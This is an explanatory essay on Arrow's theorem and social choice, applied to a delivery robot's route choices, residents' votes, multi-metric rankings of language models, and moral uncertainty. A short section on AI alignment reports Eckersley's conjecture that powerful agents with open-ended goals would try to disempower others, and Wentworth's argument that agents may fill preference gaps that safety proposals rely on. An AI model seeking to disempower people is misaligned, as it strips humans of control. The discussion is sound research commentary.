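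Design teams can also choose by discussion. The engineer Stuart Pugh recommended a chart that marks each design as better than, worse than or the same as a reference design on every criterion. He warned that the scores "are for guidance only and must not be summed algebraically". The team discusses the chart, so at least this part of the method has no general rule to which the theorem could apply. A robot that chooses its own route needs a rule that works without such a discussion.

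### Whether a criterion can change its ranking

The philosopher Susan Hurley argued in 1985 that the theorem does not apply to a person who weighs several moral values. People can rank the same options in different ways, but a value, she wrote, cannot "change its mind". If one act is kinder than another, it ranks higher on kindness, and there is no second profile in which kindness reverses that order. She concluded that it is inappropriate to require a rule for weighing values to accept every possible profile. Her argument seems to fit the robot as well. If A takes 10 minutes and B takes 14, A must rank above B on speed.

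But a designer who writes the robot's software before seeing any maps has the same reason as Arrow to consider many profiles. The rankings are not yet known, even if only one ranking is correct for each criterion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives another reason. A designer may want to know how much errors in the input, such as a wrong estimate of travel time, would change the result. Checking this also requires a rule that works for more than one profile. Neither reason requires the rule to work for every profile, however. If the longest route always uses the most fuel, the designer can ignore profiles in which it doesn't.

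Whether a criterion can rank the same options differently depends on what counts as an option. If "route A" means a particular road at a particular hour, with its traffic and tolls, its rank by speed is fixed. If it means the same road on any day, or whichever route the navigation software lists first, it may be the fastest today and the slowest tomorrow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers treating Arrow's options as labels in this way, but warns that the reading is not standard and would make nonsense of some later work in social choice theory.

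A designer who wants one rule for thousands of deliveries may still find the labels natural. The labels bring back the variety of profiles that Hurley's argument removed, but they make Arrow's independence condition much harder to defend. If each of the three criteria ordered A and B the same way on two days, independence would require the robot to rank them the same way on both days, even if A saved an hour on one day and ten seconds on the other.

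Philosophers of science have had a similar dispute about choosing between theories. Thomas Kuhn held that scientists judge theories by accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness, and that there is "no neutral algorithm for theory choice", because scientists interpret and weigh these criteria differently. In 2011 Samir Okasha treated the five criteria as the individuals in Arrow's theorem. His result was more worrying than Kuhn's because, as Gaertner explains, Kuhn thought there were several acceptable algorithms, whereas Arrow's conditions leave none.

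Okasha considered letting accuracy override the other criteria, and restricting which combinations of rankings the rule must handle, on the grounds that simpler theories tend to be less accurate. He rejected both as general solutions and argued instead for using more information than rankings, as Bayesian statisticians do when they multiply probabilities. Jacob Stegenga objected that, in most cases of scientific interest, we have only rankings that cannot be compared across criteria.

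Michael Morreau answered Okasha by attacking Unrestricted Domain, with examples from imaginary and real science in which the rankings vary too little to satisfy it. A straight line is simpler than a wavy curve whatever the data are, so the curve never ranks first on simplicity, although it may on accuracy.

One fixed ranking is enough for Arrow's conclusion to fail. Suppose that speed always ranks the robot's routes ABC, while cost and safety can rank them in any way. A rule could then always put A first and order B and C by cost. Its output is always an ordering. It respects unanimity, because speed always ranks A first, and if all the criteria agree on the order of B and C, the rule follows that order. It satisfies independence, because A's position is fixed and the order of B and C depends only on how cost ranks those two. It also has no dictator, because it ranks C above B whenever cost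 does, even though speed ranks B higher, it ranks A above B even when cost ranks B higher, and it ignores safety.

This rule meets every condition except Unrestricted Domain, but nobody should use it, because it sends the robot along A even when A is by far the most expensive and dangerous route. So even if Hurley and Morreau are right that Arrow's theorem does not cover a given set of criteria, the agent can still lack a good way to weigh them.

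### Impossibility within a single profile

Two results from 1976 reach a similar impossibility without considering more than one profile, so it is no answer to them that criteria cannot change their minds. Robert Parks proved one, and Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng independently proved the other. In place of Arrow's independence they use a condition called single-profile neutrality. It says that if every individual ranks x against y in the same way as z against w, the overall ranking must do so too. In symbols, for any x, y, z and w in the same profile:

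if, for every i, x Rᵢ y ⇔ z Rᵢ w and y Rᵢ x ⇔ w Rᵢ z, then x R y ⇔ z R w and y R x ⇔ w R z.

The robot shows how this works if it considers only speed, which ranks the routes ABC, and cost, which ranks them BCA.

| Pair | Speed prefers | Cost prefers |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | B |
| A and C | A | C |
| B and C | B | B |

Both criteria rank B above C, so by Weak Pareto the overall ranking does too. In each of the first two rows, speed favours A and cost favours the other route. By neutrality, A must then be above both B and C, below both, or tied with both. It cannot tie with both, because B is above C. The only rankings left are ABC, which matches the speed ranking, and BCA, which matches the cost ranking. The overall ranking therefore agrees with one criterion on every pair, although the robot has faced only one set of routes on one day.

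With safety included, each pair of the three routes produces a different pattern. Neutrality constrains only pairs that share a pattern, so any overall ranking satisfies it. The general theorems need a profile with enough options for patterns to recur. Morreau showed in 2014 that theorems of this kind can sometimes apply to the choice between scientific theories even where Arrow's theorem doesn't.

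The weak point is neutrality, which the economist Paul Samuelson ridiculed in 1977 with an example about redistributing chocolate. In a simple version, Ann has 100 chocolates, Bob has none, and each wants as many as possible. Bob gains and Ann loses whether she gives him 50 or all 100. The pattern of preferences is the same in both cases, so neutrality implies that if the first transfer is an improvement, the second is too. Anyone who favours the first transfer because it makes the shares equal has to reject neutrality.

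Samuelson's objection applies to the robot whenever the sizes of the differences are known. Suppose A is one minute faster than B and costs $10 more, and is an hour faster than C and costs ten cents more. A sensible owner would probably want the robot to rank them B, A, C, since saving an hour is worth ten cents but saving a minute isn't worth $10. Neutrality forbids this ranking because A is faster and more expensive in both comparisons, so it must be ranked the same way against B as against C.

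Even without those figures, the robot could score the options by their places. With three points for first place, two for second and one for third, B gets five points, A gets four and C gets three, which again gives BAC. A is one place above B on speed but two below it on cost, whereas it is two places above C on speed and only one below it on cost. Neutrality rules out using these gaps in rank, as well as the minutes and dollars. The single-profile theorems therefore answer Hurley only if an agent has no good reason to treat two pairs differently when each criterion orders both pairs in the same way.

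### Four questions about the criteria

These disputes suggest four questions to ask about an agent that judges options by several criteria.

| Question | What follows if the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Do the criteria supply only rankings, or scores that nobody can compare across criteria? | The agent can weigh a gain on one criterion against a loss on another, which Arrow's theorem does not cover. |
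| Can the rankings of some three options occur in every combination? | The proof may lack a profile that it needs, though the agent may still lack a good rule. |
| Must the agent judge each pair without considering how the criteria rank other options? | It can count places, as the Borda count does. |
| Is it unacceptable for one criterion always to prevail? | It can put the criteria in a fixed order of priority. |

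If all four answers are yes, the theorem applies to any agent that also needs an overall ordering and ranks one option above another whenever every criterion does. Ranking options this way makes sense only if the list of criteria is complete. If the robot's designer forgot about noise at night, a route that is faster, cheaper and safer could still be the wrong one.

For the robot, the answer to the first question depends on what its owner has decided. The robot can measure minutes, dollars and accident rates, but these have no natural exchange rate. A company can supply one by pricing delay and accident risk. Jacobs and colleagues doubt that designers can usually do this, partly because many people refuse to trade values such as safety for money. If the company refuses to set these prices, or if its map service only ranks the routes, the robot has to work with rankings.

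The company can check past deliveries to see whether those rankings vary freely. If speed and cost always rank the routes in the same order, they outvote safety every time and no cycle can arise. Speed then counts as a dictator in Arrow's sense, but only in the way that the conformist on the committee of three did. If tolls and traffic jams put speed and cost in conflict, and dangerous junctions occur on all kinds of routes, the designer should expect every combination of rankings.

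The robot has no obvious need to judge each pair of routes in isolation, because it sees all the routes at once and there are no voters who might misreport their preferences. In 2002, Dym, Wood and Scott recommended that engineers use a chart equivalent to the Borda count, and reported that it often leads to good designs. For the robot's three rankings, this method gives each route six points, and any fixed tie-breaking rule will settle the choice.

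Counting places can make the robot's choice depend on a route it would never take, though. Suppose a fourth route, D, is last on every criterion. With four points for first place, A, B and C tie at nine points each. Roadworks on D then end, making it faster than B and C but still slower than A. B and C drop to eight points, so A wins alone. The robot would still never take D, because D is worse than A on all three criteria.

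Finally, the company may let one criterion prevail. If safety comes first and speed only breaks ties, the robot ranks the routes CAB. Like a rule that copies one voter's ranking, this policy violates only Nondictatorship.

Scott and Antonsson wrote that dictatorship by one criterion is "not a rational solution" for engineers, while Marcel Weber argued in 2011 that scientists should let fruitfulness dictate their choice of theory. Both positions are about how much one criterion should matter. An agent whose top criterion always decides has complete and transitive preferences, makes menu-consistent choices, and picks the same route however it divides up the comparisons, so it is rational in every sense that Arrow's conditions involve. The owner of such a robot may still object when it drives an hour out of its way to avoid a tiny risk, and could set a maximum acceptable risk and tell the robot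 to take the cheapest route below it.

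## Choosing which condition to give up when only rankings are available

When several orderings really do need combining, and they come without scores that anyone can compare, a designer has to give up one of Arrow's conditions. Suppose twelve residents of a building rank three places, A, B and C, where a delivery robot could leave their parcels:

| Residents | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | ABC |
| 5 | BCA |
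| 4 | CAB |

A beats B by 7 votes to 5, B beats C by 8 to 4, and C beats A by 9 to 3. The robot still has to choose one of them, and its designer wants a rule that will also work in the next building.

Nondictatorship and Weak Pareto are poor candidates to give up. Dropping Nondictatorship lets the robot follow one resident everywhere, which is harder to accept than following one criterion. Dropping Weak Pareto gains almost nothing. *Escaping Arrow's Theorem* (Holliday and Kelley, 2022) cites a theorem by Murakami and Wilson about rules that meet Unrestricted Domain, Social Ordering and Arrow's independence. If such a rule can put any option above any other for some profile, it either has a dictator or always reverses one person's strict preferences.

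The more promising choices are these:

| What to give up | What the designer gains | What it costs | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted Domain | Majority voting produces an ordering | Some profiles have no answer | A majority cycle |
| Transitive ties, or completeness | No cycles and no dictator | Some people can veto any ranking they oppose | Most pairs end up tied or unranked |
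| Arrow's independence | An ordering for every profile | The result depends on which options are on the list | A weak newcomer changes the order of the others |
| A ranking as the output | Equal treatment of people and options, even in a cycle | Chance decides | The same rankings lead to different choices |

### Restricting the domain: single-peaked preferences

Majority voting meets every condition except Social Ordering, which it violates only at some profiles. A designer can use it safely if those profiles never occur, and in 1948 the economist Duncan Black identified a natural case in which they don't.

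Suppose five residents are deciding how late the robot may deliver. Their favourite hours are 6, 7, 8, 10 and 10 p.m., and each likes an hour less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. These preferences are single-peaked. The middle favourite, 8 p.m., beats every other hour in a majority vote, because the three residents whose favourites are 8 or earlier prefer it to any later hour, and the three whose favourites are 8 or later prefer it to any earlier hour.

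Black proved that with an odd number of voters, majority voting on single-peaked preferences always produces an ordering with the median voter's favourite at the top. With an even number, ties can make the majority ranking intransitive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Hervé Moulin's remedy of adding a "phantom" voter with a fixed single-peaked ranking.

One ranking that is not single-peaked can be enough to make majority preferences cycle. Suppose three residents are choosing between 6, 8 and 10 p.m. One ranks the hours 6, 8, 10 and another ranks them 8, 10, 6. The third is out from 7 until 9 and ranks them 10, 6, 8. Majorities prefer 6 to 8, 8 to 10 and 10 to 6. Assuming single-peaked preferences is therefore reasonable when people judge the options by the same single feature, such as lateness or price, and risky when they have other reasons. Discussion may help, since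 Christian List and colleagues found in 2013 that it sometimes brings people's preferences closer to being single-peaked.

Holliday and Kelley object that a restricted domain does not solve the practical problem of voting. No institution would write into its constitution that it will throw out all the votes if they fail a mathematical test. An artificial agent likewise needs instructions for what to do when an excluded profile occurs.

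### Ranking AI models by several metrics

Developers often rank language models by several metrics, which then take the place of voters. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, checked whether real benchmark results have enough structure for majority voting to work. Their main data covered 23 models from around 2023 and 2024 on the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. On formal logic, three of the models form a cycle:

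| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Output length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

Higher accuracy is better, and so are shorter times and outputs. GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. When the researchers searched for such a cycle among any three models and any three of six metrics, they found one in 51 of the 57 subjects.

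They then tested 3,486 combinations of a set of models and a set of metrics for three patterns that rule out cycles:

- **Single-peaked:** the models fit on a line along which each metric has one peak.
- **Group-separable:** any set of three or more models splits into two parts, and each metric ranks one part entirely above the other.
- **Near-agreement:** any two metrics disagree about at most one pair of models.

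The first two guarantee an ordering when the number of metrics is odd. The results for sets of three metrics were:

| Metrics | Single-peaked | Group-separable | Majority voting gives an ordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three for accuracy | 99.98% | 99.77% | 100.00% |
| Two for accuracy, one for efficiency | 82.39% | 88.33% | 99.94% |
| One for accuracy, two for efficiency | 39.79% | 53.61% | 80.84% |

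The top row is unsurprising, because the accuracy metrics differ only in how strictly they match a model's answer to the correct one. Small comparisons also pass easily, since three random rankings of three models are single-peaked 78% of the time, compared with 93% in the real data. The gap between real and random rankings is much larger with nine models. Majority voting on three metrics gave an ordering for 80% of the real profiles, but would do so for only 14% of random ones.

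These tests describe results the researchers already had. A developer who wants to rely on a pattern needs a reason to expect it to continue. Even when all 57 subjects fit a pattern, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate among similar subjects extends to about 6%.

Gordienko and colleagues therefore suggest what to do if none of the patterns holds:

1. Check whether majority voting gives an ordering anyway.
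2. If it doesn't, look for one model that beats all the others.
3. If there is none, take the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it, and choose within that group by whatever matters most in the application.

A test of this on 80 OpenML data sets compared seven older machine-learning methods on accuracy and two running times. Only four data sets fitted any of the patterns, but majority voting gave an ordering on 40. On another 21, one method beat each of the others in majority votes, and on 18 of the remaining 19, voting produced a shortlist smaller than the full set. A developer who needs only a winner can succeed more often than one who needs a complete ranking.

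### Letting ties be intransitive

A designer can ask for less than an ordering instead of excluding profiles. The mildest change is to require strict preference, but not indifference, to be transitive, which is enough for Plott's path independence. However, this results in Gibbard's group of people who prevail when they agree and can each veto a ranking they oppose. Gibbard (2014), in *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma*, calls such a group a "liberum veto oligarchy", after the right of any member of the old Polish parliament to block a decision. The paper dates from 1969, although a journal published it only in 2014.

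The proof of Arrow's theorem needs only a small change to show why such a group must exist. Take any two decisive groups and the following profile:

| Individuals | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Members of both groups | ABC |
| Members of the first group only | CAB |
| Members of the second group only | BCA |
| Everyone else | CBA |

Everyone in the first decisive group prefers A to B and everyone in the second prefers B to C, so the output ranks A above B and B above C, and therefore A above C. Only people in both groups prefer A to C, and everyone else prefers C to A. The output therefore agrees with the overlap against everyone else. By Step 1 of the proof, which uses only the transitivity of strict preference, the overlap is then decisive over every pair. It cannot be empty, because then everyone would prefer C to A and the output would violate Weak Pareto. Repeating the argument shows that the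 people who belong to every decisive group also form a decisive group, which is the oligarchy.

Each of them also has a veto. If the output could ever go against one member's strict preference, a similar construction would show that everyone else forms a decisive group, so that member would not belong to every decisive group.

A designer who wants to treat the twelve residents equally must put them all in the oligarchy. The rule then ranks one place above another only when nobody objects, so A, B and C all tie. If people ranked two options at random, three people would all agree a quarter of the time, but twelve would all agree only one time in 2,048.

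Requiring only that there be no cycles helps a little more. Suppose there are m options, nobody reports a tie, and one option ranks above another only if more than (m − 1)/m of the voters prefer it. A cycle has at most m links, and fewer than 1/m of the voters oppose each link, so at least one voter must support every link. Nobody with a transitive ranking can do that, so there are no cycles. With three options, the threshold is two-thirds. Nine of the twelve residents prefer C to A, which is enough to rank C above A. Eight prefer B to C, but that is exactly two-thirds and the rule requires more. The robot can therefore rule out A but cannot decide between B and C. With ten options, ranking one above another would require the support of more than 90% of voters.

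Holliday and Kelley cite a theorem by Julian Blau and Rajat Deb about rules that satisfy independence, avoid cycles, treat options alike and never penalise an option for gaining support. If there are at least as many options as voters, any such rule gives some voter a veto.

### Leaving some options unranked

Dropping completeness instead allows the group ranking to leave pairs of options unranked where people disagree. The unanimity rule, which ranks x at least as high as y only if everyone does, then meets Arrow's other conditions. But the argument about overlapping groups doesn't depend on completeness, so the vetoes remain.

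Leaving two options unranked can still be more useful than declaring a tie, because an agent may pick either of two tied options but can stop and ask when it finds them unranked. In benchmarking, *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (2024) leaves optimisation algorithms unranked against each other when the evidence conflicts, instead of forcing them all into a single order. Readers can then see which algorithms are worse than another in every respect, and which are better in some respects and worse in others.

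#### Eckersley's argument against utility functions

Some writers think that an advanced AI system should have such gaps. In 2018 Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argued that systems making high-stakes decisions about human lives should not have a utility function, or any other complete ranking of outcomes. The argument relies on conflicts between principles in population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different people exist. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius found many such conflicts. One of them goes as follows:

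1. Start with a population in which everyone has an excellent life. The first principle says that some population of this kind is at least as good as any whose lives are barely worth living.
2. Make these people slightly happier and add many others whose lives are barely worth living. By the second principle, this makes things no worse.
3. Replace this population with an equally large one in which everyone has the same welfare, slightly above that of the people added. If there were enough of them, the third principle says that this is at least as good.
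4. Now make everyone slightly happier, although their lives are still barely worth living. By the fourth principle, this is better.

The last population is better than the first, which contradicts the first principle. No complete and transitive ranking can satisfy all four.

This argument doesn't need Arrow's theorem, because it involves four principles that conflict when applied to one ranking, with no list of individual rankings and no rule for combining them. Eckersley sets the theorem aside, saying that some of its assumptions may not apply to AI systems. He lists two: the impossibility of comparing people's preferences and "the need for incentive compatibility", meaning that nobody should gain by lying. The second is not one of Arrow's assumptions.

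Eckersley's first remedy is to leave some pairs of populations unranked. At least two links in the cycle must then be missing, because transitivity would fill in a single missing link from the others. The second remedy is to give the agent probabilities for different orderings. In a cycle with k links, at least one principle must then be violated with probability 1/k or more. An equal mixture of ABC, BCA and CAB again achieves this minimum.

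The agent still has to decide what to do. Eckersley suggests that it could do nothing, ask for supervision, choose at random or look for a better option. If it has probabilities for which action is best, it could take the most likely one when that leads the runner-up by some margin, and otherwise ask for supervision. He also conjectures, without proof, that powerful agents whose goals are open-ended and certain will nearly always try to disempower others, and that agents with uncertain goals will not unless the others threaten many different goals.

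The argument gives a good reason for an agent to be unsure about values, but uncertainty alone does not rule out a utility function. An agent that is unsure which of several utility functions is right can maximise their average, which gives it a complete ranking of its actions. Eckersley's case depends on the further claim that there is no acceptable exchange rate between the competing goals.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) defends incomplete rankings with a model in which a robot learns what one human wants. If the human has to choose between two options that she cannot compare, she may not always choose the same one, and the robot will mistake this for irrationality. The robot avoids this error if she can leave the options unranked. Because the robot has only one person's preferences to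 learn, this argument doesn't need Arrow's theorem either.

#### Agents as committees

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth once argued that an agent can have gaps in its preferences without anyone being able to exploit it. For example, it can refuse to swap mushroom pizza for anchovy and also refuse the reverse swap. He proposed modelling such an agent as a committee of subagents, each with its own utility function. The committee follows the unanimity rule, accepting a trade only if no subagent objects.

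Wentworth later changed his mind in *Why Not Subagents?*, which uses the example of two people sharing a pizza. John ranks the toppings sausage, pepperoni, mushroom, anchovy, cheese. David ranks them sausage, anchovy, pepperoni, mushroom, cheese. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John refuses to trade mushroom for anchovy, and David refuses to trade anchovy for pepperoni.

John and David can do better by making a contract in advance. John gives up his veto over swaps from mushroom to anchovy with some probability, and David gives up his veto over swaps from anchovy to pepperoni with another. If they choose the probabilities so that they have anchovy as often as before, the only overall effect is that they have pepperoni more often and mushroom less often, which both prefer. When neither uses his veto, they act on the complete ranking sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese. Wentworth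 concludes that agents with such gaps in their preferences have an incentive to fill them, which would be a problem for safety proposals that rely on the gaps.

The argument has weaknesses, most of which the post acknowledges. John and David need to agree on how likely each offer is, and their bargaining must not break down. They also have to plan ahead when they sign the contract, even though they ignore the future when they trade.

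The contract also gives John and David a single ordering, though their rankings differ and neither is a dictator. This doesn't contradict Arrow's theorem, because the contract has to work only for their actual preferences, and it uses chance and information about future offers. A general rule that produced a complete ordering for every possible pair of rankings, using only the rankings, would still have to violate one of Arrow's other conditions. The Borda count, for example, orders the toppings as the contract does but violates independence.

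### Giving up independence

Holliday and Kelley use two profiles to show why a sensible rule might violate independence:

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First profile | ABC | BAC | ABC |
| Second profile | ABC | BCA | CAB |

In both profiles, voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B and voter 2 prefers B to A, so Arrow's independence condition requires a rule to rank A and B the same way in each. Ranking A above B is reasonable in the first profile. The second profile is the familiar cycle, where a rule that treats voters and options equally and avoids cycles cannot rank any option above another.

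Holliday and Kelley propose a weaker condition. A's advantage over B must depend only on how people rank those two, but the size of advantage A needs to be ranked above B may depend on everything else. Other preferences can then turn a ranking of A above B into a tie or leave the two unranked, but they cannot reverse the order. Split Cycle, one rule that meets this condition, cancels the narrowest win in each cycle. For the twelve residents, this is A's win over B. B still beats C and C still beats A, so B is the only undefeated place, and the robot can leave the parcels there. But the designer gives up a complete ranking, because the rule does not rank A against B.

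The Borda count keeps the complete ranking but allows reversals. The best argument for it is that a voter who puts five options between x and y probably has a stronger preference between them than one who puts them next to each other, and the Borda count uses this information. The economist Eric Maskin has proposed a modified independence condition that also allows this. Under his condition, the ranking of x and y may depend on which of them each person prefers and on how many options that person puts between them. For three options, *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* (Gendler, 2024) presents rules that satisfy the modified condition but are far from the Borda count. For more than three, *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda* (2024) proves that the Borda count is the only rule that satisfies both the modified condition and some standard requirements,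 including equal treatment of voters.

The number of options someone ranks between two others is only a rough guide to the strength of their preference, because it depends on who drew up the list. Suppose three residents prefer A to B and two prefer B to A, so A wins. Someone then adds B′, a spot beside B that everyone considers slightly worse than B. The first three residents now rank the options A, B, B′, and the other two rank them B, B′, A. If first, second and third place earn three, two and one points, B gets 12, A gets 11 and B′ gets 7, so adding B′ has made B the winner.

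The same thing happens with benchmarks. Gordienko and colleagues took the 15 most accurate models on high-school world history and averaged their ranks for accuracy, time and length, which is equivalent to a Borda count. Claude 3 Opus came third and GPT-3.5 fifth. When the researchers added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15 but faster than Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3 Opus fell to fifth, behind GPT-3.5. Adding a model reversed the order of two others in 44 of the 57 subjects. A company could exploit this by entering several versions of its own model, so whoever runs such a ranking should control the list of entrants.

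Restricting which profiles can occur is not a practical way to make the Borda count satisfy Arrow's independence condition. *Arrow's single peaked domains, richness, and domains for plurality* (2024) finds that the Borda count satisfies this condition, or a related one about removing options, only on small domains with few possible winners.

#### An agent unsure between moral theories

The philosopher William MacAskill has applied the Borda count to a single agent that is unsure which moral theory is true. If the theories quantify how much better one act is than another on a common scale, the agent can maximise expected "choice-worthiness" as it would expected utility. In the interview *Will MacAskill on normative uncertainty*, he recommends the Borda count when the theories only rank acts or share no common scale.

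The agent weights each theory's points by how probable it thinks the theory is. Suppose it gives 40% to a theory that ranks three acts ABC, 35% to one that ranks them CBA, and 25% to one that ranks them BCA. If the agent followed the most probable theory, it would choose A, which the other two rank last. The weighted Borda scores are 1.8 for A, 2.25 for B and 1.95 for C, so the agent chooses B, which no theory ranks last.

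The theories serve as voters here, and Arrow's theorem applies if the agent wants a rule that works for any rankings they might supply. Dependence on the list of acts is awkward because there is no natural way to list them. An agent can always divide "give to charity" into many slightly different acts.

Gustafsson's *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* raises another problem. A series of choices made by the Borda count can turn out worse according to every theory the agent takes seriously. Suppose an agent gives equal probability to three theories and faces three separate offers. Each offer is one unit better than refusing according to two of the theories and three units worse according to the other, which is a different theory each time. With two options, the Borda count follows the majority, so the agent accepts all three offers. According to each theory, the agent then gains one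 unit twice and loses three units once, which leaves it one unit worse off than if it had refused every offer. This is true even though one theory's units can't be compared with another's.

### Choosing by lottery

A designer who needs a choice, and not a ranking, can let chance decide between the options in a cycle. Let m(x, y) be the number of people who prefer x to y minus the number who prefer y to x, and let pₓ be the probability of choosing x. These probabilities form a maximal lottery if, for every option y,

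Σₓ pₓ m(x, y) ≥ 0.

*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023), which uses maximal lotteries to rank AI agents, explains them as a game. You pick a lottery, an opponent who knows your choice picks another, and your score is the margin between the two results. A maximal lottery guarantees that you won't lose on average, whatever the opponent picks, and a computer can find one quickly.

For the twelve residents, A beats B by 2 votes, B beats C by 4 and C beats A by 6. If a, b and c are the probabilities, the conditions are:

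| Compared with | Condition |
|---|---|
| A | 6c − 2b ≥ 0 |
| B | 2a − 4c ≥ 0 |
| C | 4b − 6a ≥ 0 |

The only solution is a = 1/3, b = 1/2 and c = 1/6, which makes all three expressions equal to zero. In a cycle of three, the probability of each option is proportional to the margin between the other two. B is the most likely choice because its only defeat is the narrowest of the three. Only the ratios between the margins matter, so margins of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 would give the same lottery.

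If one option beats all the others, a maximal lottery chooses it with certainty. Adding near-duplicates of an option doesn't help it. In the example with B and B′, A beats both, so A wins as it did before B′ was added.

*Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) proves that maximal lotteries have two properties that no rule can combine without using chance. The first is that if two separate groups would choose the same lottery, they also choose it when they merge. The second concerns sets of similar options that everyone ranks next to each other, and it implies that adding a near-duplicate to a set does not change the chances of the options outside it. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (2026) restates the result that maximal lotteries are the only method with both properties.

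Arrow's theorem doesn't rule this method out, because the method produces a lottery, not an ordering. The method also doesn't judge each pair separately, since the chances of A and B depend on how both compare with C. One drawback is that the robot might choose A even though nine of the twelve residents prefer C to A. The probabilities can also jump when only a few rankings change. If two residents with the ranking ABC changed it to BAC, B would beat both other places and its probability would rise from one half to one. The residents might accept a lottery as a way of taking turns if the robot repeats the choice every day, but a lottery would be harder to defend for a single choice that affects them for years.

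### Rules that reward lying

So far the residents have reported their rankings honestly, but one of them could gain by misreporting. Under the Borda count, B and C tie with 25 points each and A has 22. If a resident who ranks the options BCA reports BAC instead, C loses a point and B wins alone. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s, covers every rule that always picks a single winner without chance, accepts every profile of rankings, and allows at least three options to win. Under any such rule, either someone can sometimes get a better result by misreporting their ranking, or one person's favourite among the possible winners always wins.

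Arrow's theorem, unlike the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, does not concern lying. Its conditions conflict even if everyone is honest, or if the rankings come from a stopwatch and a price list. The two theorems are related because proofs of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem connect the chance to manipulate a rule with violations of independence. Iain McLean defends independence for that reason, although Arrow did not. When no one supplying the rankings has a stake in the result, a designer can ignore the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem but not Arrow's.

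Single-peaked preferences avoid both. In the vote on delivery hours, the resident who wants 6 p.m. gains nothing by asking for 5, because the median remains 8. Asking for an hour later than 8 could only move the result further from 6.

### How often common rules fail

Both theorems show that failures must exist, but not how often they occur. To estimate how often, McComb, Goucher-Lambert and Cagan (2017), in *Impossible by design?*, asked 51 students to rate 3D-printed drinking mugs that varied in height, width and handle. They excluded 15 students who gave noticeably different ratings to two identical mugs. They then built a statistical model of preferences from the remaining ratings and used it to simulate teams of 3 to 15 people choosing among three to six mugs. For comparison, they simulated teams with random rankings.

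The researchers tested five rules. Plurality counts first places, veto counts last places against an option, and instant runoff repeatedly removes the option with the fewest first places. The fourth rule was the Borda count. The fifth, Copeland's rule, gives an option one point for each rival it beats by a majority and subtracts one for each rival that beats it. A rule passed if its ranking respected unanimity and kept the same order when the researchers removed mugs or added another.

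| Rule | Passed with random rankings | Passed with mug preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Copeland | Over 10% | Over 65% |
| Borda | Over 10% | About 40% |
| Plurality, veto and instant runoff | Under 2% | Under 5% |

In more than 95% of cases with mug preferences, Copeland's rule and instant runoff also left nobody able to gain by lying. Under veto, this was true in just over half of cases. Copeland's rule did best when there were many people and few options, passing the first test more than 80% of the time.

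McComb and colleagues say that adding and removing mugs tests Arrow's independence condition, but like the example of the dead candidate, this changes the options rather than people's preferences. The test is also strict, because a swap between the two worst mugs counts as a failure even if the winner stays the same. They mention earlier work by Dym, Wood and Scott, who found that the Borda count's failures rarely affect the top options.

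The two columns differ because the simulated team members had broadly similar tastes in mugs, which made majority cycles less common than with random rankings. When there are no cycles or ties, Copeland's rule reproduces the majority ranking, and removing an option doesn't change the order of the others. A designer can run the same kind of simulation on rankings from the people an agent will serve or the criteria it will apply. Copeland's rule still needs a tie-break. In the twelve residents' example, each of the three places wins one comparison and loses one, so all three finish with zero points.

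## Using scores instead of rankings

The twelve residents supplied only rankings, so the robot's designer had to give up one of Arrow's five conditions. A designer who can collect more information may be able to keep them all. If the inputs are grades or scores that mean the same thing no matter who gives them, some simple rules meet all five conditions, once those conditions are restated for grades or scores.

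### Grades with a shared meaning

Suppose each voter gives every option one of five grades: excellent, good, acceptable, poor or terrible. Grades give more information than a ranking, since a voter who prefers A to B might grade them good and acceptable, or good and terrible. The grades are still ordinal, because they don't specify whether the step from good to excellent is as large as the step from poor to acceptable.

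Median grading lists each option's grades from best to worst, takes the middle one, and orders the options by their middle grades. In this example, the voters have the same rankings as in the majority cycle:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 (ABC) | excellent | good | terrible |
| Voter 2 (BCA) | terrible | excellent | poor |
| Voter 3 (CAB) | acceptable | poor | good |
| **Median** | acceptable | good | poor |

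The overall ranking is BAC. A cycle cannot arise, because each option has one median grade and the grades come in a fixed order.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy restates Arrow's conditions for grades and explains that median grading meets them all when the number of voters is odd and at least three. Two of the conditions are easy to check:

- **Independence:** if every voter gives A and B the same grades in two profiles, the rule must rank A and B the same way in both. It does, because A's median depends only on A's grades and B's median only on B's.
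- **Nondictatorship:** suppose one voter grades A good and B poor, while everyone else grades A poor and B good. A's median is then poor and B's is good, so B ranks above A. The same test works for any voter, so nobody is a dictator.

This independence condition is weaker than Arrow's original. If voter 1 lowers B's grade from good to poor, all three rankings stay the same, but B's median falls to poor and A moves into first place. Arrow's condition forbids this change in the outcome, but the restated condition allows it because one of B's grades has changed. Voter 1, who wants A to win, could lower B's grade dishonestly, so grading does not remove the incentive to misreport.

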